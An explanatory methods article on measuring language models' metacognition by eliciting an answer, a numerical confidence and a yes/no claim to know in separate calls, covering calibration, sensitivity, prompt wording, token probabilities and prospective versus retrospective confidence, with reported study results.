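# Measuring what language models know about their own knowledge by asking separately for an answer, a confidence and a claim to know

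## What the three questions measure and why they are asked separately

A language model, a computer program that produces text in reply to text, will reply to almost any factual question whether or not its training has supplied the answer. Researchers study metacognition in language models to find out how well a model can tell these two cases apart. Metacognition means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. The term comes from psychology, as do most methods for measuring metacognition. In one of the simpler methods, researchers give a model the same question three times, asking once for an answer, once for its confidence and once for whether it knows the answer.

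TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with short answers, includes the question "Which city does David Soul come from?" Suppose an experimenter uses it in three separate calls to a model, with replies invented here for illustration. In the first call, the experimenter asks the question (the answer query), and the model replies "Chicago". In the second, the experimenter gives the question again but asks for the percentage chance that the model would answer it correctly (the confidence query), and the model replies "70". In the third, the experimenter asks whether the model knows the answer, yes or no, and the model replies "No" (its knowledge claim). Soul, an American actor, was born in Chicago, so the model has answered correctly, rated itself more likely right than wrong, and denied knowing the answer. Whether these replies are incoherent depends on what each one measures.

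A call is a single request to a model. The model generates its reply from its parameters, which were fixed in training, and from its context window, the text it can read at that moment. In an independent call, that window contains no earlier exchange. So "Chicago" was not in the window when the model above returned "70", and neither "Chicago" nor "70" was there when it returned "No".

### A definition borrowed from psychology

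Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide a person's thinking into two levels. The object level does the learning and remembering, and the meta-level holds a model of the object level. Monitoring passes information up to the meta-level, as when a student notices that they haven't learned a chapter, and control passes it back down, as when they decide to reread it. The three questions concern only monitoring.

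"David Soul comes from Chicago" is a first-order, or type 1, judgement because it is about the world. The "70" and the "No" are second-order, or type 2, judgements because they are about the model's own answer or its ability to give one. A type 1 response is marked against the facts. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that a type 2 response is marked by whether the subject's own type 1 response was correct. A model that wrongly answers "Boston" is therefore marked right on the type 2 question if it claims not to know.

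Nobody can observe awareness of one's own knowledge directly, so psychologists define metacognitive monitoring operationally, as the statistical correspondence between subjective reports and objective performance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to language models. Nelson and Narens defend the approach by comparing introspection to a telescope, which early astronomers trusted to show the sky faithfully but a student of optics examines to find out where its image is accurate and where it distorts. They likewise treat introspective reports as data to explain. This suits language models rather well, since an experimenter can score a model's reports without first settling whether the model introspects. However, reports may correspond to performance for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge, such as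 a tendency to report low confidence on questions that look hard.

In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no consensus on what metacognition means for language models, and many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model revises its own output. The psychologists' definition is narrower, but it yields a quantity that researchers can check.

It originated in studies of the feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows something one cannot currently recall. Hart (1965) reported two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe the procedure in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*. People first tried to recall the answers to general-information questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar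 system. For each question they failed, they then predicted whether they would recognise the right answer if they saw it. Finally, they took a multiple-choice test (Pluto, Venus, Earth, Jupiter). Hart found the predictions relatively accurate, and dozens of later studies found them reliably above chance but far from perfect. Nelson and colleagues point out that part of the shortfall comes from the test, because a person who rightly predicts that they won't recognise the answer may still pick Jupiter by luck.

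The version for language models follows Hart's logic, but the model judges every question, including those it can answer, and its judgements are compared with its own free answers. In their first experiments, Nelson and Narens found that people's judgements about newly studied number-word pairs were highly consistent on retest but predicted almost nothing about which pairs they would recognise. Similarly, a language model with random sampling switched off will usually return the same number to the same prompt, but this consistency is not evidence that the number predicts anything.

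### What each report adds

The answer query records performance. Without it the other two replies would have nothing to correspond to.

The confidence query records a graded belief, so an experimenter can rank questions by how certain the model is and compare its stated chances with how often it is right. The query can come before the model answers (prospective confidence) or after (retrospective confidence). *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) measures prospective confidence by showing the model a multiple-choice question and asking only for the percentage chance of getting it right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measures retrospective confidence by using another call, after the model has answered, to ask for a whole number from 0 to 100.

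The knowledge claim is a single yes or no, so it carries less information per question, but it shows where the model draws the line between knowing and not knowing. Nelson and Narens describe a similar threshold in people. In their account of memory search, a person who has not found an answer keeps looking while the feeling of knowing stays above the threshold for claiming to know, and gives up when it falls below it.

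The claim to know can add information that the confidence doesn't give. A model that gives a confidence of 70 may still not claim to know the answer, because nothing fixes the threshold for claiming to know at 50%, and there are several reasons to expect it elsewhere.

One reason to ask the questions separately is that a model can be likely to answer correctly without knowing the answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers at random would be right about three times in four, even if it had no idea what a composite number is.

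The wording of the query also affects how confident a model must be before it claims to know an answer. Park and colleagues tell the model to reply yes "if you know and are sure about the answer" and no if it is uncertain, which asks for more than better-than-even odds. Their TriviaQA results are consistent with that reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93% of the questions correctly but claimed to know only 82% of them, and on the questions it claimed not to know, its answers were still right 82% of the time. That last figure was 77% for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for GPT 5.2. If the models said no only when they thought an answer was less than 50% likely to be correct, and their estimates were roughly accurate, fewer than half of those answers should have been correct. Either the models need to be well over 50% confident before they say yes, or they underrate themselves on these questions. The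 claims alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, which is a good reason to ask for a numerical confidence as well.

There is also evidence that a model's confidence and its threshold for acting on that confidence are separate parts of the process. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four large models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of abstaining. Confidence measured in the first round predicted well which questions each model would abstain on in the second. From this relationship they estimated an implicit threshold, the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. On this account, the threshold belongs to the policy that the model applies to its confidence, so it can change while the confidence stays the same.

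Smaller models' decisions match their stated confidence much less closely, at least when they are deciding whether to abstain, which is not quite the same as disclaiming knowledge. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to answer only if their chance of being correct exceeded a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Moon also asked the models to state their confidence, and found that they answered questions only about 6 percentage points more often when that confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Their decisions to answer or abstain therefore hardly followed a cutoff in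 stated confidence, at 50% or any other value.

### Calibration, sensitivity and response bias

Park and colleagues show why raw agreement between a model's claims to know and its actual correctness can mislead. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and claims to know the answer to every one. Its claims are right 80 times out of 100, but they don't indicate which 20 answers are wrong. A program that printed "yes" every time without reading the questions would get the same score.

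The model has a strong response bias, a general tendency to say yes (or to give high numbers) whatever the question. It lacks metacognitive sensitivity, the degree to which its reports separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. A model can also be biased towards saying no. Suppose a second model, also right 80 times out of 100, claims to know 40 of its correct answers and none of its wrong ones. Its claims agree with the facts only 60 times, counting the 40 justified yeses and the 20 justified noes. It therefore does worse than the first model on raw agreement, even though every answer it claims to know is correct, while a yes from the first model adds no information beyond the overall success rate. Fleming and Lau describe the human counterpart, a person who rates every trial as low confidence out of shyness rather than an inability to introspect.

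High raw agreement can be misleading in practice. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest raw agreement of the three commercial models that Park and colleagues tested, at 90.7%. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored two points higher by always replying yes. Always replying yes would also have given the other two models higher scores than their actual claims did.

A model is well calibrated if, among the questions where it states 75% confidence, it is right on about 75%. A well-calibrated model can still have no sensitivity. If the first model states 80% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. A model that gave 99% to each of its 80 correct answers and 90% to each of its 20 wrong ones would separate them perfectly but be badly overconfident. Results are usually less extreme. *Metacognition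 and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) shows results for GPT-3.5 in which a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time, although the model's confidence was too high overall.

Calibration can be repaired without improving self-knowledge. Park and colleagues observe that if a model is right 80% of the time, lowering every stated 99% to 80% removes nearly all of its calibration error. The model is still no better able to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

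### P(IK) and P(True)

Both kinds of second-order report trace back to work by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which introduced two quantities still in use. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability a model assigns to being able to answer a question, before anyone has proposed an answer. P(True) is the probability it assigns to a proposed answer being correct.

To measure P(True), the researchers had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option. For P(IK), they added an output to the model and trained it to predict its own success. They randomly sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were correct, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", making the correct P(IK) two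 thirds. Knowing, defined this way, is a matter of degree and applies to the question as a whole, while P(True) applies to one answer.

After the largest model was trained on TriviaQA, it was tested on new TriviaQA questions. In 86% of pairs, its P(IK) was higher for a question it could mostly answer than for one it mostly could not. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the figure fell to 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. P(True) tended to stay near 50% unless the prompt included worked examples.

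Later experimenters often skip the training and simply ask the model. Moon, for instance, gets both quantities by prompting, in calls separate from the answer, and cautions that neither is a probability of being correct until it is recalibrated on questions with known answers.

### What separation buys and what it costs

If the experimenter asked all three questions in one conversation, the context would already contain the model's assertion that David Soul comes from Chicago when the model was asked for its confidence. A high number might then reflect whatever in the model's training produced "Chicago", or it might merely be consistent with the earlier answer, and the experimenter could not tell which. Park and colleagues use independent contexts to keep this self-confirmation out of the knowledge claims. Similarly, a model that has just claimed not to know may decline a question it would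 otherwise have answered correctly. Experiments would be needed to measure how large this carry-over is, but separate calls prevent it.

Asking the questions in separate calls also makes agreement between the reports more informative. If a "yes" and a "90" come from the same conversation, the model may have written the second reply to match the first. It can't do this in separate calls, so any agreement must come from the question itself and how the model processes it. Both reports may still rely on the same shortcut, since a question that looks easy may draw both a "yes" and a high number.

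A drawback of asking separately is that the three reports may not concern the same answer. When the model returned "70", it had written no answer in that call, and the answer it would have given there may not have been "Chicago". With random sampling, if 20 of 30 sampled answers are correct, a confidence of 67% matches the model's accuracy on the question, but a single graded answer is either right or wrong. Even without random sampling, a change in the surrounding instructions can change the answer. Moon ran the models without random sampling and still found that answers differed between prompts, often enough that comparisons between the models' decisions and their self-assessments changed depending on how those cases were handled.

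An experimenter can make the confidence number refer to a specific answer by copying "Chicago" into the confidence query and asking how likely that answer is to be correct. But the query then contains a proposed answer that the model itself generated, which matters because Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible.

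## Writing and running the three queries

An experimenter running the three queries has to choose a question set, write a prompt for each query, make separate calls that share only the question, and decide how to read the replies. Each choice can shift the reports, so it is safest to settle them all on a small pilot set and then keep them fixed.

### Choosing the questions

Short factual questions are the easiest to work with. Park and colleagues chose TriviaQA because answering its questions takes little more than retrieving a fact, so fluency and reasoning skill hardly affect the result. With a reasoning problem, people often can't tell whether they can solve it until they have tried, so 50% confidence beforehand may be a sensible forecast rather than a lapse in self-knowledge.

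The set must also be hard enough for the model to get some questions wrong. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, gave OpenAI models invented case histories and asked whether each patient was more likely to have Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive impairment from depression. GPT-5.5 chose correctly on all 108 trials that had a right answer, so its confidence on right and wrong answers could not be compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 93% accuracy on TriviaQA, and at that rate 1,000 questions yield only about 70 wrong answers. A pilot run of the answer query alone will show whether a set is too easy.

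One remedy is to generate questions of adjustable difficulty. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* does this with arithmetic, where longer numbers make harder questions. Its multiple-choice options for 48213 × 87 all have the same first and last digits, so a model can't find the right one just by estimating the product or working out its final digit.

### Prompts in use

Park and colleagues pair a direct question (the answer query) with a meta question (the knowledge claim), each asked in a separate context. The direct prompt is "Answer the following question with keywords", followed by the question. The meta prompt begins "Do you know the answer to the following question?" It then tells the model "If you know and are sure about the answer, just return 'Yes'" and "If you don't know the answer or are uncertain, just return 'No'". The same question follows.

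The instruction to return a single word is important. Park and colleagues show examples in which they put only "Do you know the answer?" before a question, and the models sometimes answered the question, rightly or wrongly, instead of saying yes or no.

This pair yields no number, so an experimenter who wants all three reports has to add a confidence query. The confidence prompt in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* tells the model that it will have to "guess your likelihood to be right on a given question" and gives it the format "Accuracy prediction: X%". The question and its options follow, and the prompt ends with "Accuracy prediction:", so the natural continuation is a number. The prompt never asks for the answer. The matching answer prompt contains the same question and options but ends with "Answer: Option (", so the model produces a letter next.

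Prompts that end mid-line suit base models, which continue a text rather than follow instructions. In the study, instruction-tuned models received the same raw text, without the chat formatting they were trained on. Before any training on the task, the models' stated percentages barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04 on average). The missing chat format may explain some of this, but the study didn't test the prompt with and without it.

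Other confidence prompts forbid solving the problem. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model "Do not solve the problem" and uses a scale from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 100 (certainly correct). A separate prompt has the model solve the problem step by step. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tells the model "Do not solve it at all" before asking for a percentage. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also forbids solving, but it tells the model to think briefly about the complexity of the reasoning, the number of steps and the ways it could fail. This may well improve the forecast, but it is a poor choice for measuring self-knowledge because it directs the model to judge how hard the question looks, which an outside observer could also do.

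### "Do you know?", "Can you answer?" and "Will you be correct?"

These three wordings can have different right replies, although they look interchangeable. A model that doesn't know the product 48213 × 87 beforehand can still answer, and will be correct, if it has room to work it out. A model that can only guess among four options should say it doesn't know the answer, but put its chance of being correct at 25%.

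"Can you answer?" is the most ambiguous of the three, since a guess is also an answer. *AwarenessBench* (2026) narrows it by asking the model for a yes or no on whether it can answer the question correctly. A yes is then closer to a prediction of success than to a claim to know, so the yes rates aren't directly comparable with those of Park and colleagues.

"Would you answer correctly?" carries another risk, because models may take "would you" as a request to state a policy. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports this effect in models' predictions of their own behaviour. When asked about "you", models tended to declare what they would not do, and over 70% of their numerical predictions were exactly 0. When asked about AI models in general, they reasoned about how often the behaviour occurs, and about half of their predictions were exactly 0. The effect may be weaker for trivia, since the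 paper's questions were about conduct rather than knowledge. Asking for "the chance that your answer is correct" easily avoids it.

The most useful pair of questions for the second-order reports is "Do you know the answer?" and "How likely are you to answer correctly?", because they elicit different information. The experimenter should also decide whether to include the words "and are sure", which raise the threshold for a yes, and apply that decision to every version of the prompt.

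### Yes or no, a number or a word

Park and colleagues prefer a yes or no for the main report because it is less ambiguous and avoids people's habits on rating scales, such as staying near the middle. However, a model on the borderline may flip from yes to no after a trivial change, and the recorded reply doesn't show that it was close.

Numbers have a drawback too, because models use few of the available values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100 on questions of general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2's most common value was 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

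Dai and Wang then changed the scale and found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100. This held for all six models and for a seventh added as a check. They measured it by metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity scaled by the model's performance on the task, with 1 as the benchmark. Efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. The gain was the same size for these two models at three levels of sampling randomness, and for GPT-5.2 under two changes of wording.

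Scales of 0 to 5 and 0 to 10 generally did worse than 0 to 20, but part of this may come from the scoring. To compute efficiency, Dai and Wang counted a reply as high confidence if it was above 90% of the range (or 95%, in a second version). The 90% cutoff includes scores of 91 and above on the 0–100 scale, and 19 and 20 on the 0–20 scale, which is nearly the same. On the 0–10 scale only a 10 counts, so a reply of 9 goes in the low group even if it stands for 93% confidence. The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 is therefore more trustworthy.

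It still doesn't show what happens with separate elicitation, because the models gave their answer and their confidence in the same reply. A separate confidence query may produce a different spread of numbers. Rounding also persists when the scale changes. In Llama 4 Maverick, multiples of five received 92% of the probability on the 0–100 scale and 67% on the 0–20 scale, although they make up only about a fifth of the values on the first scale and a quarter on the second.

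Unusual ranges are worse than either. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69, because the models' replies still clustered near the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, as many as 21% of one model's replies fell clearly outside the range.

If the experimenter means to compare confidence with the frequency of correct answers, the end points of the scale should be labelled "certain to be wrong" and "certain to be right". Dai and Wang instead define 0 as no confidence at all and the top as absolute certainty. A model that is guessing among four options could fairly reply "0" on that scale, yet its chance of being right is 25%. For this comparison, 0–100 is the natural main scale because its numbers are already percentages, and 0–20 is a good second scale on which to repeat the test.

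Verbal classes, such as "likely" or "almost certain", are a weaker choice. They can rank a model's answers, but the experimenter has to assign a number to each phrase before checking calibration. They also seem less stable. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how consistent stated confidence is when the prompt changes. Prompts offering a choice of verbal expressions agreed less with the other prompts than those with a new numerical scale or new vocabulary did. Models of up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble with the verbal prompts.

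### Reading the claim from token probabilities

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token before it produces one. Where the interface returns these probabilities, an experimenter can recover a graded report from a yes/no query. Park and colleagues use the share of the yes-or-no probability that falls on yes:

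D = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose the experimenter sends the knowledge claim about David Soul, and the model gives a probability of 0.45 to "Yes", 0.05 to "yes", 0.27 to "No" and 0.03 to "no", with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. Adding the variants gives 0.50 for yes and 0.30 for no, so D is 0.50 / 0.80, or 0.625. On another question, the totals might be 0.78 for yes and 0.02 for no, which makes D 0.975. With random sampling off, the model replies "Yes" to both, so the experimenter needs the probabilities to see that yes led by much less on the first question.

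The probabilities of the variants need adding up because one word can correspond to several tokens, depending on capitals and the spaces around it. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* sums over such variants when reading the probabilities of option letters. It also helps to record the total probability of yes and no. If their probabilities are only 0.015 and 0.005, D is still 0.75, even though the model would write something else 98% of the time.

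D is a form of token confidence that measures how strongly the model leans towards claiming to know. It is not the probability that the answer is correct, and a response bias towards yes will raise it on nearly every question.

Numerical replies allow a similar readout. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) records the probability that a model assigns to each whole percentage from 0 to 100. If a model assigns 0.5 to "70%", 0.3 to "90%" and 0.2 to "95%", it will reply "70%" with sampling off, but the weighted average is 81%. Such averages can distinguish between questions for which the model would reply with the same round number.

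Many commercial interfaces don't allow these readouts because they don't return token probabilities, which developers usually call logprobs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error that requests to GPT-5 series models can produce: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A reasoning model writes hidden working before it replies, so even if the interface returned the probability of "Yes", that number would depend on working that may already contain a verdict. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the logprobs field as always empty.

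Support also varies with the settings. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on the forum, a user reports that these two models returned token probabilities with reasoning switched off, but returned an empty list when the request also forced the reply into a fixed data format. An experimenter should therefore send one test call with the study's exact settings before planning to use D.

Without token probabilities, the probability of a yes can be estimated by sending the same query many times with random sampling on and counting the yeses. For the David Soul example, 20 replies would estimate the probability of 0.625 with a standard error of about 0.11, but would take 20 times as many queries. A single reply with sampling off takes the least compute and is good enough for a first run if the set has enough questions.

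### Keeping the calls separate

Each query should start a new conversation, as each of Nazzal's trials did. An API is better for this than a chat application, where the experimenter would also have to turn off any memory carried between conversations. Sending fifty questions in one prompt would save money, but the queries would no longer be separate, because the model would read its earlier replies as it wrote the later ones.

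Published descriptions can be unclear about whether the queries are run separately. *AwarenessBench* describes its yes/no query in one place as a separate conversational turn and in another as a separate dialogue. Only a separate dialogue counts as separate elicitation, because a new turn in the same conversation leaves the answer in the context window. The benchmark uses a single query to get the answer and a confidence score, so both come from one reply.

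The question text must be identical in all three calls, including the punctuation and the order of any options. The simplest way to ensure this is to store each question once and have a program insert it into the templates. The system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, should be the same in every call or absent, and it shouldn't mention the other queries. A line such as "You will later rate your confidence" can lead the model to hedge its answer, and "You are taking part in a test of self-knowledge" may make its responses more modest in all three calls. Web search and other tools should be off, or the answers will come from the web while the confidence ratings are based on something else.

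Hidden reasoning is harder to deal with, because a reasoning model that receives only the confidence query can work out the answer in its hidden text and then rate it, whatever the prompt forbids. For this reason, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) set the reasoning budget to zero when they asked models to predict their success on programming tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept "none" as a level of reasoning effort. The answer query needs the same setting. Otherwise the experimenter compares confidence reported without hidden reasoning to performance achieved with it.

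Temperature controls random sampling. The usual setting is 0, which makes the model pick the most likely token each time, but some interfaces don't allow it. A contributor to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, also on OpenAI's forum, notes that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that support differs by model. When temperature can't be set, repeating a few hundred calls will show how much the replies vary by chance.

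### Refusals, unreadable replies and records

The rule for reading replies should be strict, and the experimenter should write it before seeing any data. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* lets the model generate five tokens and looks for a number followed by a percent sign. If there is exactly one, it is recorded as the confidence. Otherwise the reply is invalid. In a pilot that didn't explicitly request an integer, Dai and Wang found that about 8% of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90". Asking for "one whole number and nothing else" prevents most such replies.

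A stricter method is to have the interface enforce a format. Nazzal required every reply to fit a template with three fields and had no unreadable replies in 135 trials. The forum report suggests that enforcing a format may make the token probabilities unavailable. Some interfaces also don't enforce the template. Anthropic warns that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores the setting that guarantees replies will follow it.

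Discarding unreadable replies can distort the results, though the practice is common and Dai and Wang follow it. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 60 of its confidence replies are unreadable, 50 of them on questions it gets wrong. Leaving out those 60 questions raises its apparent accuracy from 70% to 73% and removes a sixth of its wrong answers. For each query, the experimenter should report the number of unreadable replies separately for correct and wrong answers.

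Refusals need their own category because a model that declines a medical question on safety grounds has given no evidence about what it knows. If a model is asked whether it knows the answer and replies "No, but I think it's Chicago", a rule that takes the first word counts the reply as a no, and one that accepts only single-word replies counts it as unreadable. Either rule is defensible if it applies to every reply. The experimenter must not ask the model to clarify in the same conversation, since the first reply would influence the second. The experimenter can instead send the original prompt again in a new conversation, with a fixed limit on the number of retries.

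Nazzal saved both the raw and the parsed output of every trial, so a later reader can apply a different rule. The record should also contain the full prompt, the settings, the time and the exact version of the model. Park and colleagues list dated versions for two of their commercial models, such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. The third, gemini-3-flash-preview, has no date in its name, so someone repeating the experiment can't be sure of reaching the same model. Mixing the three kinds of call throughout the run, rather than running each kind in turn, makes it less likely that an unannounced update will affect only one of them.

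### Using several wordings

Small changes in format can move confidence by several points. Nazzal gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, three versions of each of 45 case histories. One version labelled the two diagnoses A and B, another reversed their order, and a third named the options. Compared with the first version, naming the options lowered confidence by 3.2 points on average (p = 0.002), while reversing the order had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Naming the options added no evidence, yet it had two thirds of the effect of leaving out important clinical information, which lowered confidence by 4.8 points. The study tested only one model on one diagnostic choice, and the model gave its diagnosis and confidence together, so the size of the effect may not carry over to separate calls.

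Other results also suggest that the wording of the confidence query needs particular care. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, the robustness of stated confidence averaged 0.913 when the confidence prompt changed and 0.986 when the answer prompt changed. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave confidences between 0 and 1 on 100 questions under two equivalent wordings, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This suggests that the ranking of questions is fairly stable across wordings, but calibration could still differ, because a wording that lowered every score by 0.1 would leave the correlation unchanged.

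Different wordings of the confidence question seem to use some of the same components inside a model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) searched a small Qwen model for the components that inflate its stated confidence, then repeated the search with three other wordings, including "How certain are you that it is correct?" Six to eight of the top ten components recurred each time.

Three wordings per query are a reasonable minimum. The following set is for confidence before answering, and the question follows each prompt.

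| Query | Main wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Answer this question in a few words. | Give only the answer, as briefly as you can. | Reply to this question with a short answer and nothing else. |
| Confidence | How likely are you to answer this question correctly? Do not answer it. Reply with one whole number from 0 (certain to be wrong) to 100 (certain to be right). | Without answering, estimate the percentage chance that your answer to this question would be right. Reply with one whole number from 0 to 100. | What are the chances, from 0 to 100, of your getting this question right? Reply with one whole number and do not give the answer. |
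| Knowledge claim | Do you know the answer to this question? Reply only Yes or No. | Is the answer to this question something you know? Reply only No or Yes. | State whether you know the answer to this question. Reply with one word, Yes or No. |

The second version of the knowledge claim reverses "Yes or No" in case the model favours whichever option comes first. None of the knowledge-claim prompts mentions being sure, so they should get more yes answers than Park and colleagues' prompt.

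With 1,000 questions, the full set takes 9,000 calls. The experimenter should score every confidence and claim wording against the answers to the main answer prompt because, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out, studies that vary the prompt usually change the answer under examination too. The other two answer wordings show how often rewording changes the answer. Reporting a score for each wording is better than reporting only the best score or the average. If rewording the confidence query moves a model's average confidence by three points, a two-point difference between two models is no evidence that one is more confident.

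## Asking for confidence before or after the answer

The confidence prompts in the last table contain only the question, so they measure prospective confidence. To measure retrospective confidence in separate calls, the experimenter runs the answer query first, then copies the model's answer into a new query and asks how likely it is to be correct. The experimenter can also include the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The model then sees some of its earlier output, but unlike in a shared conversation, the experimenter chooses which parts to include.

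To compare the two timings, the experimenter should change as little else in the prompt as possible. The prospective query can keep its main wording from the table. The retrospective query can give the question and the answer, then ask "How likely is your answer to be correct? Do not answer the question again." Both should use the same scale and endpoint labels. Both should also keep the word "your", since a model may rate an answer differently when the prompt attributes it to the model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* isolates this effect by presenting the same multiple-choice answer either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's question.

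### Two different probabilities

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish two quantities that a confidence number can stand for:

P(correct | question)

P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

The bar means "given". The first is the probability that the model will answer correctly, averaged over all the reasoning and answers it might produce. The second is the probability that one particular answer is correct, given the reasoning that led to it. If a query includes the answer but not the reasoning, the quantity to estimate is P(correct | question, answer), which is conditioned on more information than the first and less than the second.

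Suppose a model with random sampling on answers "Chicago" to the David Soul question two times in three and "Boston" the rest of the time. Its prospective confidence should then be 67%. The model might reasonably report 80% if the retrospective query contains "Chicago" and 40% if it contains "Boston". These three reports are consistent, because two thirds of 80 plus one third of 40 is 67. In general, P(correct | question) is the average of P(correct | question, reasoning, answer) over everything the model might write, so prospective and retrospective confidence can differ on a single question without being inconsistent.

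If a model's confidence averages 85% before it answers and 70% afterward, over the same 1,000 questions, at least one of the two measures must be miscalibrated, because both averages should be close to the model's accuracy.

Random sampling also limits how well a prospective report can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions once each, with a 90% chance of being right on half of them and a 30% chance on the other half, and reports exactly those chances as its confidence. It would get about 45 right and 5 wrong in the first half, and 15 right and 35 wrong in the second. If we then pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher confidence 66% of the time, and the two tie 31% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, even though the reported confidence matches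 the model's success rates perfectly. A retrospective report could reach 1, because it can differ between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. So a higher AUROC after answering does not necessarily mean better self-knowledge.

Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence both before reasoning and after answering. The training target for the first confidence was the share of 32 sampled answers that were correct, and the target for the second was whether the answer in that reply was correct. On TriviaQA, the larger model's average confidence before reasoning was nearly the same when its answer was correct (89.9%) as when it was wrong (88.5%). After answering, its confidence averaged 79.7% when the answer was correct and 52.5% when it was wrong.

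When the smaller model was asked whose secretary Della Street was, its confidence rose from 20% to 90% after it recalled in its reasoning that she worked for Perry Mason. When it was asked who murdered Lana Clarkson, its confidence fell from 80% to 20% after it wrongly settled on David Lee Roth. However, the models wrote both confidence numbers in a single reply, with the reasoning and answer between them, so the second number may partly depend on the first.

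Finlay and colleagues also trained a model to give only the prospective number. On mathematics, the 30-billion-parameter version had a very low expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.023. Researchers calculate ECE by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. But the model's AUROC was only 0.508. It had apparently learned to state roughly its overall success rate on every problem.

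### Kale's two comparisons

Sahil Kale compared asking for confidence before and after the answer in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026) and *Beyond Calibration* (October 2026). Both papers call the confidence given before the answer a "feeling of knowing" and the confidence given after it a "judgement of learning". The second label is confusing because psychologists usually use it for a prediction of how well someone will later remember what they are studying. They call confidence in an answer just given "retrospective confidence".

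In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 TriviaQA questions, 500 mathematics problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles. The models estimated their chance of solving each problem, answered it with step-by-step reasoning, and then rated their confidence in the answer. Kale instructed them not to solve the problem when giving either confidence rating, and turned off random sampling. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better.

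| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | TriviaQA | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
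| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

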